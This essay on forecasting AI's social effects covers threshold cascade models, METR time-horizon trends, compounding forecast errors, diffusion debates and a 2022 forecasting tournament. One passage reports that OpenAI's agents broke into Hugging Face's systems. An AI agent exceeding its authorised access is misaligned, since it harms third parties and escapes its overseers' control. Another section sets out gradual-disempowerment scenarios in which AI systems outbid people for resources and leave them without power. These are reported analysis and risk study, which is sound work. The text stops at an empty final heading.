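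In a hypothetical crowd of 100 people, one person has a threshold of 0 and will riot alone, one has a threshold of 1 and will riot if one other person does, and so on up to 99. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window. The person with a threshold of 1 joins in, followed by the person with a threshold of 2, until all 100 people are rioting.

If someone with a threshold of 2 takes the place of the person with a threshold of 1, the same person still breaks a window, but the riot ends there because nobody else is willing to join a lone rioter. The average threshold has risen only from 49.50 to 49.51. Granovetter imagined that newspapers would report a crowd of radicals in the first square and one demented troublemaker among solid citizens in the second.

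The same could happen with 100 universities deciding whether to let AI mark their exams. AI could end up marking exams at every university in one country and at only one university in another, even if the universities in both countries had almost identical attitudes. Anyone who saw only the results would probably conclude that the two countries had very different values.

The general rule is short. Let *F*(*x*) be the share of people whose threshold is *x* or lower, and let *r*(*t*) be the share who have acted by round *t*. Then:

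*r*(*t* + 1) = *F*(*r*(*t*))

The process stops when *F*(*r*) = *r*. Granovetter also tried thresholds that follow a bell curve with an average of 25 per cent. As he widened the curve, the final number of rioters rose slowly to about six, then jumped to nearly 100 when the standard deviation passed about 12.2.

A similar jump occurs if the average falls while the width stays the same, as might happen if AI became a little cheaper every year. The table applies the rule to a large population with a standard deviation of 12.2.

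| Average threshold | Share who eventually adopt |
|---|---|
| 30% | 0.8% |
| 28% | 1.5% |
| 26% | 3% |
| 24% | Almost 100% |

A pollster who tracked the average threshold would see it fall steadily and have no reason to expect the result in the last row. Even then, the change would start slowly. With an average threshold of 24 per cent, only 16 per cent of people have adopted after nine rounds, but over 99 per cent have after twelve.

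The same population can also settle at more than one level of adoption. *Notes for a history of the critical mass model* gives this as the main finding of the economist Thomas Schelling, who studied similar models at about the same time. When the average threshold is 26 per cent, adoption can stay at 3 per cent or at almost 100 per cent, and the tipping point between the two is about 11 per cent. If a temporary subsidy raised adoption to only 8 per cent, adoption would fall back once the subsidy ended, but at 15 per cent it would keep growing.

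### How far to trust the threshold model

Granovetter acknowledged several limits of his model. It allows only two choices, such as joining or not joining, and doesn't explain where people's preferences come from. It also assumes that each person reacts to the whole group, whereas most people pay more attention to their friends. The complete riot in his famous example is fragile. When Granovetter's team simulated friendships, the crowd with thresholds from 0 to 99 usually produced a single rioter. Chance can also prevent a riot. If crowds of 100 are drawn at random from a large city with the same mix of thresholds, about half produce one rioter or none.

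People may also not know what others have done. Granovetter mentions villagers who hide their use of birth control, so their neighbours don't realise that their own thresholds have been reached. Office workers who hide their use of AI could delay a change in the same way, and the change could happen quickly once they admitted it.

The hardest problem for forecasters is measuring thresholds before people act. If a researcher infers them afterwards from the order in which people joined, the model will fit any outcome. Granovetter describes how David Dozier instead used data on family planning from 18 Korean villages to predict adoption in five others. The threshold model beat standard methods only when women's background characteristics explained more than half of the variation in their thresholds. Even that result needs caution because some of those characteristics could not have been measured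 in advance.

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) questioned another assumption, that people follow their thresholds exactly. They gave each simulated person a small chance of acting too early or too late, which made crowds more predictable. At Granovetter's critical spread of thresholds, with exact thresholds, about a quarter of groups of 100 reached nearly full participation and the rest failed. With a little randomness, all of them reached it within 25 rounds, because somebody acted early whenever the cascade would otherwise have stalled. Randomness could also start a cascade in a group where nobody was willing to go first.

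The effect was stronger in groups of 1,000 and much weaker in groups of 10. So the idea that two nearly identical societies can end up very different is less convincing when millions of shoppers make the decisions, since chance will fill most of the gaps, and more convincing when a few companies or governments decide. If one of five leading AI developers abandons a safety rule, the other four may follow, but if it keeps the rule, there may be no other developer to start the process.

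### How disruption spreads between areas of life

A cascade among insurers or universities is still too narrow to count as super-disruptive. *Generalized Disruption* (Beraja and Yuchtman, 2025) describes how AI could disrupt several areas at once, mainly politics, labour markets and property rights, and how those disruptions could affect one another.

Their political evidence includes research they did with colleagues in China. Police there bought more AI surveillance technology after unrest, and these purchases made later unrest less likely. Weak democracies and autocracies also imported such technology from China in years when they had unrest. In San Francisco, by contrast, public concern about surveillance led the city to ban police use of facial recognition in 2019.

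Beraja and Yuchtman say that self-driving vehicles threaten workers on low and middle incomes, while generative AI threatens many who are well paid. They think the economic case for government help is weaker for the well-paid group, but that the political pressure for it may be stronger because these workers have more influence. Estimates of the threat from self-driving vehicles depend on what is counted. They cite one estimate that these vehicles could affect 15 million American workers to some degree, and another that self-driving trucks could replace up to 294,000 long-distance drivers.

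Property rights are the least familiar of the three areas. AI can make a resource valuable before anyone has settled who owns it. Few people argued over who could copy old news articles in bulk until companies needed text to train AI systems. *The New York Times* then sued OpenAI, and Getty Images sued the maker of an image generator. Beraja and Yuchtman expect similar disputes over genetic data, the air above cities (for delivery drones) and pavement space (for delivery robots). AI output has also become contested, since a company can use one model's answers to train a rival model.

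These disruptions can reduce or worsen one another. If AI puts many people out of work, a government could use AI to find those who need help and direct money or training to them. But if AI has also damaged public debate, unemployment might lead to extremism, and the government might respond with AI surveillance. Companies in a dispute over data could use AI's influence on the media to sway public opinion and the outcome of lawsuits.

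The evidence for disruption within each area is much better than the evidence for these interactions, which are mostly conjecture. The Chinese research is the closest to an exception, since it connects unrest to purchases of AI, and those purchases to less unrest. But it covers only one interaction in one political system, and doesn't show that disruption in the labour market would spread to the courts or the family.

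### From lost influence to loss of control

Kulveit and colleagues' argument about gradual disempowerment extends this kind of interaction to its limit. In outline, it has six steps:

1. People influence institutions deliberately, for example by voting or going on strike, but also without trying, because employers, armies and tax offices need them.
2. AI becomes better or cheaper than people at more and more tasks, and competition pushes firms and states to use it.
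3. Workers lose income. Pay for labour makes up about 60 per cent of US output, and consumer spending about 70 per cent, so people who lose their wages also lose much of their power as customers unless someone redistributes the money.
4. Governments collect more tax from AI profits and less from citizens, so they have less reason to educate or listen to them. Police and soldiers who might have refused an order give way to machines that won't.
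5. Attempts to repair one institution put more strain on another. If the state pays everyone an income, for instance, people come to depend on the state just as it stops depending on them.
6. People can no longer command resources or influence what happens.

In the milder version of the last step, people stay comfortable but have little say. In the extreme version, AI systems outbid people for land and energy, and many people struggle to meet basic needs in a rich economy. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) presents a similar scenario as a flowchart that runs from widespread use of AI, through job losses, to people being unable to afford to survive. It concludes that much of the risk management would have to happen outside AI laboratories, in how society adopts AI and provides for people.

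The fourth step has a partial precedent. Kulveit and colleagues point to "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and can be less responsive to their citizens. However, Norway has remained a democracy despite its large oil income. It already had strong democratic institutions when it found oil, so the order of events may matter a great deal.

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh describes an accumulative catastrophe, in which harms that people usually class as ethical or social problems build up until they pass critical thresholds. Her main scenario includes manipulation, cyberattacks, surveillance, loss of trust, economic instability and violations of rights. These harms weaken the systems that help a society recover from shocks, and make one another worse. Eventually a shock that the society could once have absorbed causes it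 to collapse. Most writers on the subject instead imagine a decisive catastrophe, in which a superintelligent system destroys or permanently cripples humanity in one event.

If a fake video causes a run on a bank, an official denial might stop the run within a day, provided most people trust the regulator and the news. After years of fakes have destroyed that trust, the same video might bring down several banks. The loss of trust would then be the main cause of the failures.

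Kasirzadeh's account therefore ends in a breakdown. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, the economy and the state may keep working very efficiently but no longer serve people. Someone watching only for a crisis could miss this second outcome.

### What about resistance?

Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, criticises both accounts in detail in *Why do we need social singularity?*, published in August. He accepts that it is useful to study social systems as well as machines, but objects that the two accounts include only feedback that makes the problem worse. As jobs and rights disappear, people notice, argue about the causes and organise, and any of these could slow AI down or change its direction. An account of how people lose control has to explain why this resistance fails.

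Jedlička's historical examples include the Luddites, who attacked textile machinery in England in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing rioters, who destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023, American screenwriters went on strike, partly to win limits on the use of AI. He thinks that workers threatened by AI may organise better than earlier workers because many are highly skilled. He also doubts that disempowerment would be global, since the United States, China and the European Union have very different institutions and are already adopting AI at different speeds.

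AI could also divide people. Those whose income or friendships depend on it may defend it, while those who feel that it restricts their freedom may oppose it. Jedlička imagines the two groups becoming political enemies. He calls the resulting upheaval a "social singularity" if expectations of very advanced AI change society enough to redirect AI development. This could happen before such AI exists.

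Kulveit and colleagues had already partly answered this objection. They expect companies that profit from replacing workers to have political influence, and they expect AI surveillance to make protest less effective. The findings from China give some support to the point about surveillance. Jedlička's examples are weak evidence that resistance works, since he concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived.

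Even a failed revolt can be a huge disruption. Public concern can also sometimes restrict AI, as San Francisco's ban shows. Granovetter's model applies to protest as well, because a person is safer in a large march than in a small one. Surveillance raises people's thresholds for joining, while a sudden wave of job losses might lower them. It would therefore be very hard to predict whether resistance will fail or suddenly spread.

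If Jedlička is right, a smooth slide into disempowerment is less likely, but the future won't necessarily be safe. He accepts that some paths may still end in disempowerment, and that events might unfold as the gradual accounts describe for years before unrest erupts. Forecasters therefore have a wider range of outcomes to consider.

### Does gradual change leave time to adapt?

If AI takes decades to change society, people may have time to retrain, pass laws and correct mistakes. This is a serious objection to the idea that small advances could be super-disruptive. Societies have coped with many slow changes, including the movement of most workers out of farming. People disagree about how fast AI will spread, but even slow technical progress doesn't guarantee enough time.

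In the threshold example with an average of 24 per cent, adoption takes seven rounds to reach about 10 per cent and only five more to include almost everyone. Suppose a government starts to reform its tax and training systems when adoption reaches 10 per cent, and needs six years. If each round lasts a year, it finishes a year after almost everyone has adopted AI. If each round lasts three months, it finishes almost five years after. A government that started at 3 per cent would have more time, but would find it harder to persuade voters that there was a problem.

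Time is also less useful if people lose the power to act as it passes. Workers can win concessions by striking while their employer needs them, but not once AI can do their jobs. If the argument about gradual disempowerment is right, the people with the clearest evidence of the problem would be the least able to act on it.

The objection is stronger when adoption is uneven. If firms' break-even prices vary widely, the first job losses come years before the last. If countries move at different speeds, as Jedlička expects, the slower ones can learn from the faster ones' mistakes. Competition makes this harder, because a country that waits may fear losing its industries or military position.

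Early decisions can also be hard to undo. Jedlička gives the example of railway gauge, the distance between the rails. The United States had more than twenty incompatible gauges before the Civil War, and the Union's victory helped one of them become the standard. Changing a gauge becomes very expensive once railways have laid a lot of track. Decisions about who may own AI systems, or which jobs the law reserves for people, could likewise be easiest to change in the early years, when AI has affected few people and most voters have little reason to care.

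## Where forecasts of social effects go wrong

A forecast of how AI will change society is a series of forecasts, each of which depends on the one before and can go wrong in a different way. For example, someone forecasting in January 2026 how many bookkeepers in her country would lose their jobs to AI by January 2028 had to extend a technical trend, estimate what AI could then do in a bookkeeper's job, and guess how many firms would use it. She then had to work out the effect on jobs and allow for how voters, unions and governments would respond.

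### Extending the trend

METR tracks AI progress by the length of the tasks, mostly in software, that a system can complete. A system's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the system completes with a 50% success rate. In its January update, METR (2026) found that the time horizon had doubled every 196 days across the full series of models since 2019, and every 89 days across models released since 2024.

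A quantity that doubles every *d* days grows by a factor of 2^(730 ÷ *d*) in two years. The best system in the January data, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, had a time horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes. The table extends that time horizon at three of METR's growth rates.

| Models used for the trend | Doubling time | Growth in two years | Time horizon in January 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 13-fold | 70 hours |
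| Since 2023 | 131 days | 48-fold | 250 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 295-fold | 1,570 hours |

The first row amounts to less than two weeks of full-time work and the last to about nine months. Each of the three rates is correct for its own period. The data don't show whether the recent acceleration will last, so the forecaster has to judge that.

Forecasts can also shift when the way AI is measured changes. *METR have released Time Horizons 1.1*, a blog post on the update, reports that METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131 when METR changed its tasks and the software that runs them. This change raises the implied two-year growth from 21-fold to 48-fold, although AI itself had not changed. *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard* reports that later fits in METR's data gave about 188 days for the full series and 129 since 2023, so the long and short trends still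 differed widely.

### From capability to use

Even a correct time horizon for software tasks is not enough to determine what AI can do in bookkeeping. A bookkeeper chases missing receipts, notices when an invoice looks wrong and asks the owner about it. A system that gets half of this right is not much help.

Estimates of capability also depend heavily on the wording of the question. In a large survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, but the median for the full automation of labour was 2116. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models mostly drafted and researchers checked, attributes the later date partly to the time that economic deployment takes. This is doubtful, because the survey's organisers told respondents to consider feasibility,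 not adoption, for both questions. The 69-year gap more likely comes from asking about whole occupations in one question and about tasks in the other.

The next step is use, and forecasters disagree even about how much AI is used now. Anthropic (2025) reported that 40 per cent of US employees used AI at work, twice the share in 2023. *AI anxiety*, an economics newsletter, reported that less than one in five US business establishments had adopted it. Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025) notes that almost a year after ChatGPT's reasoning models were released, fewer than 1 per cent of its users had been using them on any given day.

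These figures measure different things. Most doctors in a survey by the American Medical Association said they used AI, but that included having it type up dictated notes. Only about 12 per cent used it for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 per cent the year before. If our forecaster predicts that half of all firms will "use AI" by 2028, she could be right even if bookkeepers' work has not noticeably changed.

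Researchers have few tools for forecasting AI's social effects. *Toward a new AI winter?* (2026) found only a handful of quantitative models of how AI spreads. One, from a single American university or college, had AI spreading 2.34 times as fast as the classical benchmarks. Forecasts can also fail when people copy one another. A small error in estimating how many others must adopt AI before a person does can produce a forecast of almost no adoption when almost everyone will adopt it.

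### From use to social effects and the response

If AI halves the hours needed to prepare a set of accounts, the effect on bookkeepers' jobs depends on how many more sets customers buy at the lower price:

change in jobs = change in sets of accounts × change in hours per set

Suppose AI halves the labour needed to prepare a set of accounts. If customers buy the same number as before, half the jobs go. If they buy twice as many, employment stays the same. If sales triple because small traders who never kept proper accounts start to buy them, employment rises by half. So a forecaster who is right about both capability and use but misjudges demand can still predict a fall in jobs when employment will rise.

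Early evidence on AI's effects on jobs is mixed. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) cites a study of Danish administrative records that rules out average effects on earnings or hours larger than 2 per cent two years after adoption. It also cites an American study in which employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations fell by 16 per cent relative to others. In an update of August 2026, Erik Brynjolfsson and two colleagues put that gap at 19 per cent. Both results may be right, because an average over all workers can hide a sharp drop among beginners. But forecasters who had read only one of the studies would expect very different futures depending on which one it was.

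According to *AI and jobs* (2025), a review of the evidence, AI's effects in labour force surveys and administrative records are modest compared with those in experiments, probably because firms and labour markets adjust slowly. A forecaster who multiplies the time a worker saves in a trial by the size of the workforce ignores that adjustment and can therefore overestimate the effects. Spending on new processes and training can also lower measured output at first, a pattern economists call the productivity J-curve. Someone who looks too early may then conclude that the technology has failed.

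Forecasters miss some effects entirely. Narayanan and Kapoor note that AI companions and "AI psychosis" (delusions that chatbot conversations seem to feed) surprised most observers, while the election manipulation that many people had predicted did not happen.

The public response is the last link, and technology forecasters tend to give it the least attention. CFG's *The future of AI*, a set of scenarios from a European think-tank, warns that many people underestimate how much societies may resist. There were signs of resistance early in 2026. Deccan Herald's *AI adoption* quotes William Quinn, who co-wrote a history of financial bubbles, as saying he couldn't remember a boom with "such active hostility to it". Resistance also affects the earlier links. If the bookkeepers' professional body persuades parliament to require a person to sign every set of accounts, firms will use AI differently,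 and developers may have less reason to build it.

### How the errors multiply

We can see how errors combine by treating the number of lost jobs as the product of five factors, one for each step. For each factor, our forecaster is, say, 90 per cent confident that the true value lies between a third of her estimate and three times it.

If the errors are independent and lognormal (so that their logarithms follow a bell curve), their squares add up on the logarithmic scale. The uncertainty of the product is then:

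3^√5 ≈ 12

A forecaster whose best estimate is 20,000 lost jobs might have a 90 per cent range of about 1,700 to 233,000. A government could ignore 1,700 lost jobs but would need a national programme for 233,000.

Better measurement of AI systems would help only modestly, because perfect knowledge of one of the five factors would still leave an uncertainty of 3^√4, or a factor of nine. A factor of three may also understate the uncertainty in the first step, since METR's fastest and slowest rates gave results 22 times apart.

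Independence is a strong assumption. If each pair of errors had a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because the forecaster was an optimist about everything, the product would be uncertain by a factor of about 70. If all five errors had the same size and direction, the factor would be 3⁵, or 243. Errors can also cancel. If jobs disappear faster, people may resist more strongly, which would keep the outcome nearer the middle of the range than the calculation implies.

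The model is only a rough guide. Some of the factors are shares, which can't exceed 100 per cent. More importantly, multiplying positive numbers never gives a negative one, so the calculation leaves out the possibility that AI will create bookkeeping jobs.

### Popper's argument about future knowledge

More data would narrow some of these ranges, but the philosopher Karl Popper argued that one kind of ignorance about the future can't be removed. In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he reasoned that the growth of knowledge strongly influences the course of history, and that nobody can predict by scientific methods what people will come to know. He concluded that nobody can predict the course of history to the extent that it depends on new knowledge.

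Alasdair MacIntyre illustrates the second premise in *After Virtue* (1981) with an example whose idea he credits to Popper. Somebody in the Stone Age predicts that a person will invent the wheel within ten years. A friend asks what a wheel is. To answer, the forecaster has to describe the rim, the hub and the axle, and by then has invented it. Popper thought the argument applied to machines as well, since no calculating machine could predict its own future results before it had reached them. An AI forecaster would therefore be no better able than a human to describe what it had yet to discover.

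Popper accepted that the argument still allows a lot of forecasting. An economist can predict what will happen under stated conditions, for example that a rent freeze will lead to a shortage of flats. A forecaster can also expect a discovery without knowing its content. Epoch AI's line for general capability was fairly close to later scores, although the people who drew it didn't know how companies would achieve them.

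The argument therefore matters more for longer-range forecasts. Most of the knowledge that would determine what happens to bookkeepers by 2028 already existed in 2026, but by 2060 their work may depend on ideas that nobody can yet describe.

### Which past cases to compare with

A forecaster who can't describe a future discovery can still look at how long similar technologies took to change society. But it isn't obvious which technologies are similar enough to AI to serve as its reference class.

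*AI and the Two Margins of Work* compares AI with electricity and the personal computer by dating three stages: a breakthrough, a first usable product and a mass standard. The result depends on which event counts as the breakthrough. The personal computer took ten years to go from breakthrough to mass standard, counting from the microprocessor in 1971 to the IBM PC in 1981. AI looks quite ordinary if the count runs from the image-recognition system AlexNet in 2012 to ChatGPT in 2022, which is also ten years. Counting from 1958, when Frank Rosenblatt presented the perceptron, an early neural network that learned from examples, gives 64 years.

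The economist Paul Krugman thinks people rely too heavily on electrification as a precedent for AI. In *AI and the Pitfalls of Innovation*, Krugman (2026) gives equal weight to two other episodes: the productivity boom after the Second World War, which happened without any radical new technology, and the boom that computers and the internet brought in the 1990s, which faded early in the 2000s. Someone who reasons from electrification will expect a long wait followed by a large gain, but the computer boom suggests that the gain could be over in about ten years.

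The past record is also biased. The National Research Council committee warned that a forecaster who relies only on historical data will overemphasise gradual change. This is partly because a short record can easily miss rare upheavals. If a kind of upheaval has a 2 per cent chance of happening each year, a twenty-year record has a 67 per cent chance (0.98²⁰) of containing none. Most forecasters with a twenty-year record would therefore see only steady change, and a trend line fitted to it would lead them to expect more of the same.

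A longer record has a different problem, which is survivorship bias. Makrehchi (2025) argues in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* that history contains no true singularity, since societies eventually absorbed even the largest shocks. He expects AI's typical effects to be predictable, with a small risk of extreme ones. His list of absorbed shocks includes the exchange of people, crops and diseases between Europe and the Americas after 1492. Spain absorbed that shock, but the Aztec and Inca states did not, and conquest and disease killed most of their people. If forecasters leave out the societies that failed to adapt, they will overestimate how often societies do.

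### Collingridge's dilemma

Governments could cope with poor forecasts if they could correct a technology's effects after they appeared. *The Social Control of Technology* (David Collingridge, 1980) explains why this often fails. A new technology is easy to change, but people don't yet know enough about its effects to see what needs changing. By the time they know, firms and households have built so much around the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

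AI companions for children are a plausible current case. A government could restrict them easily while few children have one, but it would have little evidence of harm and might deprive lonely children of something useful. After ten years, researchers could compare children who grew up with companions and children who didn't. By then the makers would have large revenues to defend, and many teenagers would be attached to a companion they had known for most of their lives. Social media followed a similar course. Narayanan says in a 2026 Persuasion interview, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, that research and policy took well over a decade to catch up with social media's effects.

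Collingridge advised people to stop trying to foresee every harm and to prefer decisions they can reverse. For example, a city that tries AI in its benefits office might keep enough trained staff to run the office without it. Keeping them costs money every year and looks wasteful unless something goes wrong.

The dilemma is only a tendency. Governments agreed in 1987 to limit chlorofluorocarbons, more than fifty years after manufacturers adopted them, and later phased them out. They succeeded partly because chemical companies could make substitutes that did the same job. Someone who wants to keep AI correctable might therefore ask whether each use of it will still have a substitute in ten years.

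### The dispute over how fast AI will spread

The dilemma is less severe if AI spreads slowly, because more evidence can accumulate before people depend on the technology. In a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor expect the spread of AI to take decades. They distinguish four stages: inventing AI methods, building products, deciding to use them and spreading them through the economy. Each stage has its own speed limits, so doubling the pace of invention does not double the pace of the other stages.

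They can point to the electrification of factories, which the economist Paul David studied in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). The investment newsletter Fat Tail Daily retells the story in *Mind the Gap* (2026). In a nineteenth-century factory, one large steam engine turned a central shaft, and belts carried the power to every machine. Long shafts lost power, so owners stacked the machines on several floors close to the engine. When electricity came, the owners replaced the steam engine with a large electric one and kept the shafts and belts. This made sense because the building and machines still worked, but it changed little.

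In 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories, and their share took about two more decades to reach half. The large gains came in the 1920s, when each machine got its own motor. Factories no longer needed heavy ceilings or several floors, and managers could arrange machines in the order of the work. Buildings and managers' habits had adapted long after the motor was ready. A writer for the IMF (2025) similarly expects AI to need new kinds of organisation before it reaches its full potential.

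Narayanan's best current evidence comes from software. He says in the Persuasion interview that AI already writes most code, but the number of employed software engineers is still growing, perhaps more slowly than before. He divides their work into three roughly equal parts: deciding what to build, writing it, and delivering it, which includes testing it and taking responsibility when it fails. AI has sped up the writing, and engineers now spend the time saved on the other two parts.

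Narayanan and Kapoor have not softened their view. They argued in June 2026 that AI won't replace software engineers and in August that AI agents can't yet do open-ended research on AI, according to *At a glance*, a list of their essays. Others go further. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, called AI "still a rounding error in everyday life" in September, and he thinks the AI revolution could take a century (*When will average people feel AI's impact?*, 2026). Lee Vinsel, who studies the history of technology, wrote in November that people were adopting generative AI in the most normal way imaginable (*GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, How to Think About Technology, 2026).

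One objection is that AI runs on equipment people already own, whereas electricity needed wires, motors and new buildings. *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025) found that 80 per cent of students at one elite American college had adopted AI within two years of ChatGPT's release, partly because they already had the equipment and could use it for free. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that access is not the same as diffusion, which depends on how long people use AI, what they use it for and whether they rearrange their work around it. Students can change how they write essays without asking anyone, but a hospital has to change contracts, records and liability rules. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* finds the same split, with workers adopting AI ahead of their firms, and calls the spread of AI at work fast but not unprecedented.

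A stronger objection is that AI could take over the slow parts too. In *AI is not a normal technology*, the blogger theahura (2026) writes that he knows of no reason why AI could not learn any task a person does, including managing other AI systems, since companies can pay people to record their work and then train AI on the recordings. People had to redesign factories for electric motors, but if theahura is right, AI could do much of the work of installing AI. It could study how an office operates, move its records and train its staff.

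How much time this would save depends on what causes the delay. If reorganising an industry takes ten years, four for technical work and six for changing laws, replacing equipment and reaching agreements, then AI that did the technical work ten times faster would cut the total to 6.4 years. Cutting it much further would require AI to shorten the other six years as well. Yascha Mounk, who interviewed Narayanan, suggested that new companies could avoid some of this delay by organising themselves around AI from the start, much as a new factory in 1920 had no old belts to keep. These companies would still need licences, customers and someone to be accountable when things go wrong.

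Neither side has shown that its view holds for the whole economy. Software is easy to copy and test, so AI should have replaced people there first. The continued demand for software engineers is therefore evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's view, but only for the systems available so far. In a footnote to their guide, they concede that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI systems learn to improve themselves.

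Slow diffusion would not rule out super-disruptive AI either, because it concerns only timing. Narayanan and Kapoor write that the social effects of AI in three to five years are "anyone's guess", even if its capabilities stop improving.

### Forecasts that change their own outcome

A forecast about society can affect the outcome it predicts by changing what people do, whereas a weather forecast has no effect on the weather. The sociologist Robert Merton described the classic case in 1948. A rumour spreads that a sound bank will fail, depositors rush to withdraw their money, and the bank fails.

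Forecasts about AI can help to bring about what they predict by attracting money. Private investment in AI in the United States rose from $109 billion in 2024 to $286 billion in 2025. Investors invest this much largely because they expect AI to become far more capable, and the money buys computing power that helps to improve it. Expectations can also cause damage before the technology does. An index of North American software shares fell 15 per cent in January 2026, its worst month in 17 years, because investors feared that AI would replace software.

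Warnings can prevent what they predict. In 2026 several AI companies slowed down or called for slowing down. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which argues that AI had begun to speed up its own development and calls on companies and governments to coordinate the pace. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed. Later that month OpenAI paused more of its training, according to the Associated Press, and Reuters reported that it had shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

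A forecaster who had extrapolated from OpenAI's release schedule in July would have missed all this. But it is hard to tell how much forecasts contributed to the slowdown. OpenAI acted mainly because of past incidents, although earlier warnings may have made it more willing to take them seriously. Amodei's essay is a clearer case of a forecast prompting action, since he based his argument on where he expected progress to lead. Its direct result was modest. Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, but neither promised a general halt. By November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was among the leading models.

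The effect of a pause depends heavily on its length. If the time horizon doubles every 89 days, stopping all progress for two weeks would make the time horizon on a later date about 10 per cent lower than it would have been, and stopping for six months would make it about 76 per cent lower. A pause at one company has a smaller effect on the field because its rivals continue.

It might seem that nobody can publish a correct forecast if people react to it. The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed in 1954 that this doesn't follow. Let *p* be the published probability of a serious AI accident next year and *q* the actual probability once companies have read the forecast. If the risk would be 60 per cent without any warning, and companies take more care the higher the published figure is, we might have:

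*q* = 0.6 − 0.5*p*

If publishing a forecast of 60 per cent makes people careful enough to reduce the risk to 30 per cent, the forecast is wrong. A forecaster who allows for this reaction would instead publish 40 per cent, if the risk after people respond to that figure is also 40 per cent.

This works only if the reaction is gradual. A government might impose strict rules only when the published figure is 50 per cent or higher, with the rules cutting the risk from 60 per cent to 10. Every published figure would then be wrong, because any figure below 50 would leave the risk at 60 and any figure of 50 or more would bring it down to 10. Governments often do act all at once, after a vote or a scandal.

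A forecaster can avoid this problem by publishing conditional forecasts, which Sarma and colleagues also recommend because they show officials what a decision might change. Our forecaster could put the risk of an accident at 60 per cent without new rules and 10 per cent with them. Both forecasts can be correct whatever the government decides, although only one can be tested. If she had published only the 60 per cent figure, and the government had then passed the rules and no accident had followed, her useful warning would have been recorded as a bad forecast.

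## How past forecasts about AI turned out

There is fairly good evidence that large panels forecasting several years ahead have expected too little of AI systems. People who looked only one year ahead have done better, and some people close to the industry have expected too much. The other common claim, that forecasters expect too much of AI's effect on society, is based mostly on a few famous failures, because hardly anybody recorded precise forecasts of social effects early enough for us to check them now.

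### The 2022 tournament

The best record of precise forecasts comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute held from June to October 2022. In it, 169 people estimated the dangers to humanity from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Some were superforecasters and others were experts in one of these subjects. They went through four stages of forecasting and debate. The institute rewarded accuracy and explanations that improved other people's forecasts. Participants could revise their answers until 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

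Most of the 172 questions concern later dates, but 38 had answers by mid-2025. Four of those were about AI systems' results on tests. Three covered MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on subjects from law to chemistry) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). The fourth was about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians, where AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

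The table shows the probability each group assigned to what happened and the surprise in bits (−log₂ of that probability). The probabilities come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

| Result | Experts | Surprise | Superforecasters | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 2.2 bits | 9.3% | 3.4 bits |
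| MMLU | 25% | 2.0 bits | 7.2% | 3.8 bits |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 1.2 bits | 20.1% | 2.3 bits |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 3.5 bits | 2.3% | 5.4 bits |

The Olympiad result surprised the superforecasters slightly more than five heads in a row from a fair coin would have. Using the 3-bit threshold for an unexpected result from the AI arbitrator example, the Olympiad result was the only one of the four that the experts did not expect. The superforecasters expected only the QuALITY result.

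The evidence against these forecasts is much weaker if we count them as one mistake rather than four. If the results had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would have implied about 1 chance in 32,000 that all four would happen, and the experts' figures about 1 in 500. But the results weren't independent, because language models improved at all these tasks together, so anyone who underestimated language models would have been wrong four times. If the results had been as closely linked as possible, the probability of all four would have equalled that of the least likely one, which was 2.3 per cent for superforecasters and 8.6 per cent for experts. Both groups expected too little progress on either assumption.

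The participants overestimated progress in climate technology, so they did not underestimate technology in general. For 2024, the median superforecaster expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air, and the median expert expected 0.60 million. The actual amount was 0.01 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, but superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50.

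The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology. This made their forecasts more accurate than the superforecasters' on AI but less accurate on climate technology, so their better results on AI may partly reflect optimism about their own field. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups did about equally well over all 38 questions.

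Both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public. However, individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about rare disasters that didn't happen or about quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everybody's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but it still did not clearly beat extending the trend.

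The Forecasting Research Institute had also hoped to learn whose views on the distant future deserve more trust. It compared participants' accuracy on the 38 questions with their estimates of the risk of catastrophe by 2100 and found almost no correlation. So neither people who think AI is very dangerous nor people who think it is hardly dangerous can cite the tournament as evidence that their side forecasts better.

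### Forecasts for the next year or so

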